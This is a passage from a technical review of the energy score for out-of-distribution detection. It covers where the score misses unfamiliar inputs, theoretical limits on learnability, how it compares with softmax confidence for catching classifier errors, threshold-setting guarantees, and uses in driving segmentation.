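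Peng and colleagues use the energy score to sort such a mixed collection during training. After a few warm-up passes, they set two thresholds at chosen percentiles of the labelled images' scores. Unlabelled images that score above the upper threshold join the ID data under their predicted class, those below the lower threshold serve as outliers, and training skips the rest in that pass. Earlier methods clustered similar images and forced every unlabelled image into either the ID set or the outlier set, misplacing many, especially early in training when the features were still poor. Peng and colleagues report better detection than these methods on two benchmarks with mixed outlier sets.

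The sorting step can still repeat the score's mistakes. If an unfamiliar animal already has a high energy score, the step adds it to the training data as, say, a dog, and further training then raises its score.

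## Which unfamiliar inputs does the score miss?

The energy score misses an unfamiliar input when the network gives it much the same features as a familiar one. Li and colleagues argue that we should expect this, because a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart. A network that separates cars from trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog matches a feature the network uses to recognise trucks, the network may confidently classify it as a truck.

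In their view, existing detectors don't measure whether an input came from another distribution. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the network is about the label, and distances between features measure how unusual the features are. The description of logit scores fits softmax confidence better than energy, because energy rises with uncertainty when the largest logit stays the same. The argument about features applies fully to energy, though, since two images with identical features always get the same energy score.

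### Dogs that pass for cats or trucks

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Fur alone is probably enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network didn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They don't report the energy score for this network, but it would have been computed from the same features.

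In a second test, LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, learned to tell cars from trucks. It confidently classified dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. Energy is unlikely to do much better here. If the two logits add up to zero, as weight decay encourages, energy and confidence both depend only on the gap between the logits and rank all images the same way.

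These networks are extreme cases because they have so few classes. A network that doesn't need a feature for one purpose may still learn it for another. For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, needs a lot of detail about animals. This fits the earlier CIFAR-100 experiment, in which 80 extra training classes improved detection.

### What an oracle finds in the features

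Li and colleagues estimated how well any detector could do with a network's features by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, then testing it on new images from the same sets. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector never sees the OOD images beforehand. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still below 0.95 with features from their largest network, ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2 on an internet-scale image collection.

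The oracle is linear, so a nonlinear detector using the same features could make fewer errors. They therefore go too far in describing the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features. In the earlier example with one feature and classes centred at −3 and 3, a linear classifier could rank images only by the value of that feature. If unfamiliar images were scattered around 0, its AUROC would be 0.5, although the energy score is lowest there.

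The oracle did better than the best of six ordinary detectors, including energy, on all 12 networks in the scaling experiment. The features therefore contained useful information that the detectors missed, but finding it required examples of the OOD images.

Two common remedies didn't close the gap. The first, adding a Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence, helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The second, used by ensembles and Bayesian methods, measures how much several plausible versions of a network disagree. This disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, while unfamiliar inputs remain as common as before. When Li and colleagues tried a Bayesian method on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made detection worse.

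### Misses on ImageNet

Across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD sets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning it missed about two thirds of the OOD images on average. Energy, the max logit and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) also averaged above 60%. The energy and entropy columns seem to be swapped in the detailed results, so the following figures are for the max logit, which usually behaves like energy.

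| Network | FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD | FPR95 on Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 71.0% | 46.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP pretraining | 68.5% | 44.1% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 pretraining | 44.8% | 34.4% |

Size and pretraining help the score catch more unfamiliar inputs. The share of ImageNet-OOD images that the max logit missed fell by almost half from ResNet-50 to ViT-G/14. A network trained on a huge variety of images has features for many things outside its list of classes, so it is less likely to confuse them with those classes.

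Some of this improvement may come from networks having seen the OOD classes during pretraining. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection with softmax confidence generally improved with classification accuracy, but that above about 75% accuracy the pretraining data mattered more. The best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the ImageNet-OOD images come from, and their AUROC was much higher although their accuracy was hardly different. This helps a system that will meet the same kinds of object, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would detect objects that were also missing from the pretraining data. The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k remained hard even for networks with extensive pretraining.

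Averages also hide kinds of image that the scores nearly always miss. On the striped patterns category in Textures, all the logit scores did little better than chance. A ResNet-50 was very confident about many of these pictures. ImageNet has a zebra class, so stripes may activate features that the network uses for zebras, although Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

A stricter threshold would catch more of these images, but it would also flag more familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that could each be the correct label, and the networks are much less certain about these photographs than about other ID images. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ID set, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6, which means that one of them scored lower than an unfamiliar image about 40% of the time.

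They found similar failures in text. BART, a language model, had learned from a dataset called Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right 96.3% of the time. They then gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, which uses image captions, and QNLI, which uses questions and Wikipedia text. The energy score had an FPR95 of 95.0% on SNLI, the same as a random score, and 88.3% on QNLI. (The paper's text puts all the logit scores above 92% on QNLI, but its table gives 83% to 88%.)

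The misses on QNLI matter more than those on SNLI. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART may classify its pairs correctly, and accepting them could be the right decision. The QNLI task is to decide whether a passage answers a question, which BART had not learned to do.

### Inputs far from the training data

The energy score can also be high for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Much of the argument that Hein and colleagues made about softmax confidence carries over to energy. When we scale an input $x$ up by a large enough factor $\alpha$, each logit of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate:

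$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the slope for class $k$ and $a_k$ is a constant. For large $\alpha$, the class with the largest slope dominates the sum of exponentials, so

$$S(\alpha x) \approx \alpha s_{\max} + a_{\max}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is that class's constant. If $s_{\max}$ is positive, the energy score grows without limit. If every slope is negative, the score falls without limit and the detector flags the input, even though softmax confidence still approaches 100%. The following example has three classes, with constants 1, 2 and 0.

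| Slopes | α | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, −0.6 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 0.5, 0.1, −0.6 | 10 | 0.95 | 6.0 |
| 0.5, 0.1, −0.6 | 100 | 1.00 | 51.0 |
| −0.1, −0.5, −0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| −0.1, −0.5, −0.6 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| −0.1, −0.5, −0.6 | 100 | 1.00 | −9.0 |

So energy has an advantage over softmax confidence here, but that advantage probably seldom applies. Weight decay pushes the class weights toward summing to zero. When they do, the slopes also sum to zero, so the largest slope must be positive unless all of them are zero.

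The fixed range of pixel values limits this problem for images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise for their CIFAR-10 network, typically by a factor of 8.1. Clipping such an image to the valid range leaves about 88% of its pixel values at the maximum, so it is almost white. The theorem doesn't explain why the network stayed confident about the clipped images, because they are no longer scaled-up copies of the noise. The experiment also didn't measure energy, which can be low even when confidence is high. The theorem applies more directly to data without a fixed range, such as a table of measurements in which someone has entered a length in millimetres instead of metres.

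Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images and images close to them. For CIFAR-10, this raised the typical scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3, so the problem still occurred, but only at larger scales. The AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.98 on SVHN but stayed at about 0.85 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10.

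Someone who deliberately alters an input to deceive the detector can also defeat scores of this kind.

### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies mathematically whether a better method could avoid all these failures using ID examples alone. It considers a collection of possible situations, each with its own ID and OOD distributions, and a learner that sees only ID examples. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error in every situation, given enough examples.

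Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the collection includes every situation, because the two distributions may then overlap. Suppose an image has a density of 0.2 under the ID distribution and 0.3 under the OOD one. If a tenth of all inputs are OOD, the image is six times as likely to be ID (0.9 × 0.2 against 0.1 × 0.3), and the detector should accept it. If nine tenths are OOD, it is 13.5 times as likely to be OOD, and the detector should flag it. Familiar examples contain no information about this proportion, so no learner can make the right choice in both cases. They prove a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion.

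OOD detection can fail even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. For example, ID inputs might be numbers spread between 0 and 1 except for one gap, with every OOD input at a single point inside the gap. However many examples the learner has seen, spaces remain between them, and any of these could contain the gap. A detector that accepts numbers in these spaces may miss every OOD input, but one that flags them will flag nearly every new ID input.

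Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that the problem remains even if the learner can use more examples in harder situations. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every situation where in-distribution and OOD inputs don't overlap. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

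The positive results need further assumptions. One theorem covers detectors that apply a threshold to the energy score of a large enough fully connected network. It shows that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR images. But the result has little practical value, because a learner could meet the definition by memorising every familiar image and flagging everything else, which would take an impractical number of examples.

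Fang and colleagues present the theorem as theoretical support for the energy score. However, the theorem shows only that some algorithm could find suitable weights for the network. Liu and colleagues take the weights from ordinary classifier training, which isn't designed to find suitable ones.

Far-OOD detection is easier. In the example with numbers, suppose every OOD input is more than 0.05 away from every ID input. The learner can then accept everything within 0.05 of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more examples. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works in any number of dimensions if the learner knows the minimum distance in advance. They also prove that some near-OOD detection is learnable without a minimum distance, if either the ID or the OOD density changes smoothly and the learner knows a limit on how abruptly it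 can change. A smooth OOD density has to fall to zero before it reaches the ID region, so few OOD inputs can lie very close to familiar ones.

Experiments mostly show the same difference, and in OpenOOD energy usually did better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones.

The theorems also help explain the failure on dogs. The separation they require has to exist in the space where the detector works. Pictures of dogs and cats always differ, but the network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks gave them nearly the same features. A network can therefore remove a separation that exists between the images. Working directly with pixels would preserve it, but no feasible number of training examples could cover the space of familiar images.

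### One number for different kinds of shift

Even when the energy score flags an unfamiliar input, it doesn't show what is unfamiliar about it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares energy with two other detectors on CIFAR-10 networks, using OOD inputs that include flipped photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits. The scores for each kind of input differed clearly from those for ordinary CIFAR-10 images but overlapped heavily with those for the other kinds. Classifiers that used the score to identify the kind of shift did much worse than the detectors did at detecting a shift at all. All three detectors ranked the kinds similarly, with flipped photographs closest to the familiar images and butterflies and digits further away.

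The paper also proves that any single score has this limitation. If several inputs share a score, we can make some of them more common and others rarer without changing how often that score occurs. Different distributions of inputs can therefore produce the same distribution of scores. But the proof would work just as well for a detector that reports several numbers, as long as different inputs can share all of them. Its new distributions also contain only familiar images in different proportions, so it is weak evidence about whether a score can tell butterflies from flipped photographs, and the overlap in the measured scores is better evidence.

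The paper's own detector, DISC, uses several numbers. A diffusion model removes noise from the input step by step, and DISC compares the results with the input at several noise levels, using measures of structure and visual similarity. It matched or beat existing detectors in the paper's tests and could also identify the kind of shift. Knowing the kind of shift would help whoever responds to a flag, since a corrupted picture may only need cleaning or retaking, but a new class may require retraining the classifier.

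## What does a flag tell you about the decision it guards?

Liu and colleagues designed the energy score to show whether a picture is unfamiliar, but someone who receives a flagged picture usually wants to know whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Even when the answer is probably wrong, whether the system should withhold it depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on who could make the decision instead.

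*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 to show that a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. Brightening the test photographs by a factor of four cut the network's accuracy from 94% to 38%, but it still classified some of them correctly, including one of a cat. It also classified an unaltered test photograph of a frog as a ship. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph and nothing else would reject the right answer about the cat and accept the wrong one about the frog.

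Whether to hand an input to a person depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how unfamiliar the input is and how likely the label is to be wrong. A phone that sorts holiday photographs can show a doubtful label, because a mistake does little harm. A hospital may want a doctor to check a familiar-looking scan even when the classifier is 99% likely to be right.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

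Guérin and colleagues used the known labels of their test images to simulate a perfect detector, one that flags every OOD input and no ID input. They counted how many of the classifier's wrong answers it caught, for two kinds of network and 27 OOD sets. In the 18 tests with new classes, every flag fell on a wrong answer, because none of the network's classes was correct. But the detector missed the network's mistakes on ID images, which made up over 7% of all wrong answers in more than half of these tests. It did worse on altered images and on images that an attacker had manipulated.

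The share of missed errors can be far higher in deployment, where unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Suppose a network with 94% accuracy on familiar images receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It makes about 6,000 mistakes on the familiar images and gets all 100 OOD inputs wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags only those 100, so it misses 98% of the errors.

On altered images, the detector also rejects right answers. Accuracy was 80% on CIFAR-10 photographs brightened by a factor of two, so flagging all of them would reject four right answers for every wrong one. People can disagree about whether an altered image is OOD, but they can check whether an answer is wrong by comparing it with the label.

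Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging detectors by the errors they catch, and call this out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same standard. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also adopts it, and treats OOD detection as a rough proxy for finding errors.

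Which detector looks best depends on whether it is judged on catching the network's errors or on catching OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, including energy and softmax confidence, both with and without ReAct's clipping. Clipping helped most clearly when they counted errors. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features lie within the ranges seen in training, caught the most errors but not the most OOD inputs. They used the right answers to pick the thresholds for the other five detectors, so the comparison shows those five at their best.

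### Energy and the classifier's own mistakes

Selective classification means deciding which answers to give and which to withhold. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tests how well energy does this when some inputs are OOD. Its ResNet-50 networks, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, misclassified 19% of test images from those classes.

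They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the images that the network classified correctly, whereas FPR95 normally uses 95% of all ID images. The table gives the share of other inputs accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. The bottom two rows average eight of the nine OOD sets, following the paper's grouping.

| Inputs that the system should reject | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
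| Misclassified ID images | 52.1% | 69.8% |
| OOD images, average of nine sets | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| OOD images, four sets close to ImageNet | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| OOD images, four sets far from ImageNet | 37.6% | 17.7% |

The energy score flagged more OOD images than softmax confidence did on average, but far fewer of the network's mistakes. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers on in-distribution images was 0.82, compared with 0.90 for softmax confidence. Both figures were nearly the same for a DenseNet.

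If the largest logit stays the same, the energy score rises as the logits of other classes get closer to it. Both images below are in-distribution.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 9.0 |
| 9, 8.8, 1 | 0.55 | 9.6 |

If the confidence is accurate, the network has a 45% chance of being wrong about the second image, yet energy ranks that image as more familiar than the first. Energy adds up the evidence for both leading classes, but strong evidence for two classes makes it less certain which one is right. Energy still detects errors much better than chance because hard images also tend to have a lower largest logit.

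This weakness can help energy in ordinary OOD tests. The lowest-scoring familiar images set the usual FPR95 threshold, and when the score is softmax confidence, many of these are images the network misclassifies. Energy gives them higher scores, so the threshold can rise and catch more OOD inputs. On iNaturalist's images of plants and animals, energy did better than softmax confidence in the usual test. But when Xia and Bouganis compared the OOD images only with correctly classified ones, the difference almost disappeared, and both scores had an AUROC of 0.94. Most of energy's apparent gain came from accepting more images that the network misclassified.

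The usual threshold also limits how many mistakes any score can catch. It flags only 5% of familiar images, so if the network misclassifies 19% of them, at least 14 of every 19 mistakes, or 74%, go unflagged.

Which score lets through fewer wrong answers depends on how common OOD inputs are. The first two rows of the Xia and Bouganis table imply that if 500 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, softmax confidence lets through about 1,160 wrong answers and energy about 1,440. Energy lets through fewer only if more than about 30% of inputs are OOD, or about 14% if the OOD inputs all come from the far sets. On the close sets, energy accepted more OOD images and more mistakes on in-distribution images, so it lets through more wrong answers whatever the share of OOD inputs. If a wrong answer about an OOD input is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the 30% threshold falls to about 4%.

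### Softmax confidence as a failure detector

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison on six image collections, covering ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the methods they took from the literature beat softmax confidence across this whole range.

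They tested the max logit, which usually behaves like energy, but not energy itself. To compare scores, they accepted images from the highest score to the lowest, measured the error rate among the accepted images at every threshold, and averaged these rates. The figures below are for convolutional networks, and lower is better. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

| Training data | Test images | Softmax confidence | Max logit |
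|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | mixed with Tiny ImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.56% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | mixed with SVHN | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| iWildCam | ordinary | 6.2% | 9.0% |

The max logit did better only when the test added new classes. For those tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the network misclassified, to measure only how well a score detects new classes. Leaving them in would probably have narrowed the max logit's lead.

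They also found that rounding unfairly penalizes softmax confidence in many comparisons. In 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1. This happens once the top logit exceeds the next highest by a little over 17, and all such images then get the same score. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.95 in 64-bit. The energy score avoids this problem because it stays on the scale of the logits. Some of its reported advantage over softmax confidence on vision transformers could therefore come from rounding, and anyone who repeats the comparison should use 64-bit numbers or divide the logits by a temperature first.

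### Combining familiarity and confidence

A system that has to decide whether to answer needs to know both how likely the input is to be familiar and how likely the answer is to be right if it is. Let $q$ be the probability that the input is ID and $p$ the probability that the predicted class is correct given that it is. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of a wrong answer about a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering an OOD input, and $c_{\text{hand}}$ the cost of handing over. The system should hand over when the expected cost of answering is higher:

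$$c_{\text{in}}\, q\,(1-p) + c_{\text{out}}\,(1-q) > c_{\text{hand}}$$

For example, suppose one input is almost certainly familiar ($q = 0.99$) but hard to classify ($p = 0.6$), while another is easy to classify if familiar ($p = 0.99$) but has a 30% chance of being OOD ($q = 0.7$). If both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, the expected loss from answering is 0.41 for the hard input and 0.31 for the possibly OOD one. If answering an OOD input carries a loss of 10 instead, the expected losses are 0.50 and 3.01. Regardless of the losses, a score that measures only $q$ would always rank the possibly OOD input first for handover, and one that measures only $p$ would always rank the hard input first.

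Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) analyse this joint problem formally in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. They show that a score designed for only selective classification or only OOD detection can be inadequate, and propose estimators that cover both. When the two kinds of mistake are weighted equally, the expected loss is proportional to $1 - qp$, so the best score is $qp$. With many classes, Outlier Exposure converges to nearly this score, which helps explain why it can be useful even when it detects OOD inputs less well than energy fine-tuning.

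Xia and Bouganis combine the two kinds of evidence without any OOD examples, in a method called SIRC. It starts from softmax confidence and lowers the score if a second signal, computed from the features, is unusually low. One such signal is the total size of the features. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the signal lies above its average on familiar images, the combined score is

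$$C = -(1 - p_{\max})\left(1 + e^{-(z+3)}\right)$$

When the signal is average, $z = 0$ and the second bracket is 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on softmax confidence. When the signal is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is 8.4. An image with 95% confidence then gets a score of −0.42, the same as an image with 60% confidence and an average signal.

The best version for OOD images used entropy instead of softmax confidence, along with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which familiar features mainly vary. With the same ResNet-50 networks and the same kind of threshold as before, it accepted 54.0% of misclassified familiar images and 30.1% of OOD images, compared with 69.8% and 35.3% for energy. Plain softmax confidence was still slightly better when nearly all the wrong answers were about familiar images.

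### A threshold with a guarantee

Whatever the score, the threshold decides how many familiar inputs the detector flags. A simple rule keeps this number under control without any assumption about the shape of the scores. Collect the scores of $n$ ID inputs that played no part in training, and choose a limit $a$ on the false-alarm rate. Then flag any new input that scores below the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

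$$k = \lfloor a\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With 999 held-out inputs and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 50.

The rule works if new ID inputs are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely. A new ID input is then equally likely to take any place when we sort all $n+1$ scores. The detector flags it only if it takes one of the lowest $k$ places, which happens with a probability of at most

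$$\frac{k}{n+1} \le a$$

This argument would fail with training images, because training may have raised their scores. The rule also needs at least 19 held-out inputs for a limit of 5%, and at least 999 for a limit of 0.1%. With fewer, $k$ is 0 and the detector can't flag anything.

The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, so the true false-alarm rate for a particular set can exceed 5%. The rate is typically within 0.7 percentage points of 5% with 999 held-out inputs, and within 2.2 points with 99.

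The argument doesn't involve OOD inputs, so the guarantee holds even if all of them score above the threshold and the detector misses every one. It also holds for a useless score, such as a random number, so it isn't evidence that energy is a good choice.

A false alarm in this sense may still be useful, because the network may have misclassified the flagged image. Guérin and colleagues suggest leaving misclassified images out when setting a threshold, so that the detector flags at most 5% of the correctly classified ones. They tested the idea on Outside-the-Box, which sets its limits from the training images. Leaving out the misclassified ones raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its flags still fell on errors.

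A team may care more about the error rate among accepted answers than about false alarms. Jaeger and colleagues tested an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that accepts as many inputs as possible while keeping this error rate below a target with high probability. They used CIFAR-100, a target of 15% and a learned confidence score called ConfidNet. The limit held on ordinary test images but began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily. This guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which OOD inputs by definition do not.

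### How many flags are real

When OOD inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if it meets its target false-alarm rate. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and that the detector flags 5% of ID inputs and misses 33% of OOD inputs, which was energy's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 in 2020. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 67 of the 100 OOD inputs but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs. Only 67 of its 5,062 flags, or 1.3%, are for OOD inputs.

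A better score would hardly change this. Even if a detector caught all 100 OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate, only 2% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct while the detector caught 67 OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.07%. But lowering the threshold enough to reach that rate would also let more OOD inputs through.

These flags may still be useful, because many of the familiar inputs among them are hard. The following figures apply the results of Xia and Bouganis to 100,000 inputs, again with 100 OOD inputs. The threshold here accepts 95% of correctly classified images, so the total number of flags is higher.

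| Flagged inputs | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ID, correctly classified | 4,045 | 4,045 |
| ID, misclassified | 9,091 | 5,737 |
| OOD | 57 | 65 |
| Share of flags on a wrong answer | 69% | 59% |

Without a detector, 19% of this network's answers would be wrong. Among inputs flagged for a low energy score, 59% of the answers are wrong, so the flag helps predict mistakes even though fewer than 1% of flagged inputs are OOD. Softmax confidence predicts mistakes better and flags over 3,000 more of them. These figures would differ for a more accurate network, which makes fewer mistakes for the detector to find.

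### One threshold for each class

A 5% limit on false alarms over all familiar inputs can hide large differences between classes. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* applied a single energy threshold to several networks and grouped the familiar images by predicted class. For a CIFAR-10 network, the detector accepted between 91.2% and 97.6% of images, depending on the class. For a DenseNet with 1,000 ImageNet classes, the range was 69.7% to 100%, so about 30% of the images in the worst class were wrongly flagged.

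Part of the ImageNet range is probably due to chance. If each class had about 50 test images, as in the usual validation set, chance alone would make the acceptance rates vary by about 3 percentage points, compared with the measured 4.9. With 1,000 images per class, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, chance alone would make them vary by only 0.7 points, compared with the measured 1.9.

Because of these differences, the overall false-alarm rate can rise when some classes become more common. If the CIFAR-10 network's worst class made up nearly all of the input, the rate would rise from 5% to almost 9%, even though the pictures in each class looked the same as before. An attacker could also overwhelm the people who check the flags by sending many pictures from such a class.

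The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class, using the held-out images assigned to that class. The paper reports that acceptance rates on CIFAR-10 then lay between 94.9% and 95.0% for every class. On new images, chance alone would make the rates vary much more. The thresholds were probably set on the same images used to test them, so the improvement on new images will be smaller.

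Class-wise thresholds can let more OOD inputs through. With them, the average share of OOD inputs that energy missed rose from 58% to 66% on ImageNet and from 38% to 41% on CIFAR-10, although it fell from 73% to 71% on CIFAR-100. Class-wise thresholds also need far more held-out data. By the rule for $k$, a 5% limit needs at least 19 images in every class, or 19,000 for ImageNet, and a threshold based on only 19 images is very imprecise. Rare classes remain an unsolved problem, according to the paper. One compromise is to give each common class its own threshold and use a single shared threshold for the rare classes.

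Even with plenty of data, separate thresholds only partly protect against a change in the mix of classes. The detector has to choose the threshold by predicted class because the true class is unknown. If dogs become much more common, more of the images that the network labels "cat" will be dogs, and the threshold for "cat" may no longer fit the images it is applied to.

### Drift and the cost of review

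The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds when familiar inputs start to look different, for example because someone has replaced the camera. The share of flagged inputs can reveal such a change. A detector that flags 5% of 10,000 inputs a day should produce about 500 flags, and chance should rarely move that number by more than 50. A rise to 700 would clearly signal a change, but the cause could be the lighting, the mix of classes or a new class.

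You can't detect rare OOD inputs from the daily number of flags. If 10 of the day's 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches two thirds of them, they add about six flags, which is well within the normal variation.

After a real change, the team has to set the threshold again, and it should check what the new held-out inputs contain. Suppose a new kind of object makes up 20% of recent inputs, and the team sets the threshold to flag the lowest-scoring 5% of those inputs. The detector can then flag at most a quarter of the new objects and will accept the rest as familiar.

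Every flag also takes a reviewer's time. In the example where 1.3% of flagged inputs are OOD, reviewers check about 76 inputs for each OOD one, which takes two and a half hours at two minutes each. If the only purpose is to find OOD inputs, this is worthwhile only when catching one is worth more than 76 reviews. If the purpose is to correct wrong answers, reviewers of the network that Xia and Bouganis tested would check only 1.7 inputs per wrong answer with energy and 1.4 with softmax confidence.

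A team with few reviewers can set the limit $a$ by the number of flags it can handle. If it has time to review 50 of 10,000 inputs a day, $a$ should be about 0.5%. The team can then measure how many errors the detector catches at that threshold instead of relying on FPR95.

Handing flagged inputs to a reviewer or fallback system helps only if it does better on them than the classifier, and these inputs may be harder than average for people too. Some have no single right answer, such as the photographs of several objects that Li and colleagues tested. A reviewer could say which object matters for the task, but if a label for any of the objects is acceptable, the classifier's answer may already have been good enough.

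## How does the score serve in driving, medicine and robotics?

When Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, they named driver assistance, autonomous vehicles and the identification of rare diseases among the uses that could benefit. Their experiments used whole photographs with one label each, whereas a driving system has to find one strange object in a street full of familiar ones. A hospital may replace its scanner, which can change the images the network receives. Many robots don't choose from a list of classes, so they have no class logits from which to compute the score.

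### Road scenes, pixel by pixel

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pavement. It produces one logit per class at each pixel, so the usual energy formula gives every pixel its own score. In the resulting map, an unfamiliar object should appear as a patch of low scores. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and produces class logits for each box, so each box gets one energy score. One score per object is easier to act on, but an object that the detector doesn't box gets no score.

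A 256-by-512-pixel image has 131,072 scores, one per pixel. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pixels flags about 6,550 pixels in an average frame that contains nothing unusual. These false alarms are easier to ignore when they are scattered single pixels than when they form a solid patch on the road.

Borders between known classes are a common source of uncertainty. Suppose a pixel on the edge of the pavement has logits (6, 6, 0) for road, pavement and car, and a pixel in the middle of the road has (7, 1, 0). Softmax confidence falls from 99.7% on the road to 50% at the edge, but the energy score falls only from 7.0 to 6.7. Energy's weak response to confusion between known classes makes it poor at finding the classifier's mistakes, but it is useful here because a border between two familiar surfaces shouldn't be flagged as an unfamiliar object.

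Two training methods from 2022 adapted energy to these tasks. VOS, designed for object detectors, creates artificial outliers, so it needs no outlier images. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class, draws feature vectors from the low-probability edges of these distributions, and trains the network to separate them from real objects by energy. PEBAL, designed for segmentation, pastes unfamiliar objects into street scenes and lets the network abstain at each pixel. The penalty for abstaining depends on the pixel's energy and is small where the pixel already looks unfamiliar. As with other outlier training, the network could learn the wrong cue, in this case the cut edges of the pasted objects instead of the objects themselves.

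*Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* applies its learned temperature to bounding boxes and pixels. Compared with the previous best method, it reports a 5% higher AUROC for objects and a 41% lower FPR95 for pixels.

A more recent method does not change how the network is trained. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, combine energy with the geometry of the features. They find the main directions in which the features of familiar pixels vary. For each new pixel, they subtract the average familiar feature vector and measure how much of the remaining vector's length lies along those directions. They then standardize this measure and the energy score, using their averages and standard deviations on familiar pixels, and add them with weights of 0.6 for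 geometry and 0.4 for energy.

Suppose a pixel's features fit the usual directions well, scoring 0.5 standard deviations above average, but its energy score is 3 standard deviations below average. The combined score is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.9, so the pixel looks unfamiliar, although it would have been accepted on geometry alone.

One test of the energy score used a small subset of MUAD, a driving dataset, and a network trained to recognize 19 classes. The dataset's labels mark which pixels belong to unfamiliar objects.

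| Score | AUROC over pixels |
|---|---|
| Disagreement and uncertainty of several networks (ensemble entropy) | 0.812 |
| Energy alone | 0.817 |
| Feature geometry alone | 0.828 |
| Energy and geometry combined | 0.854 |

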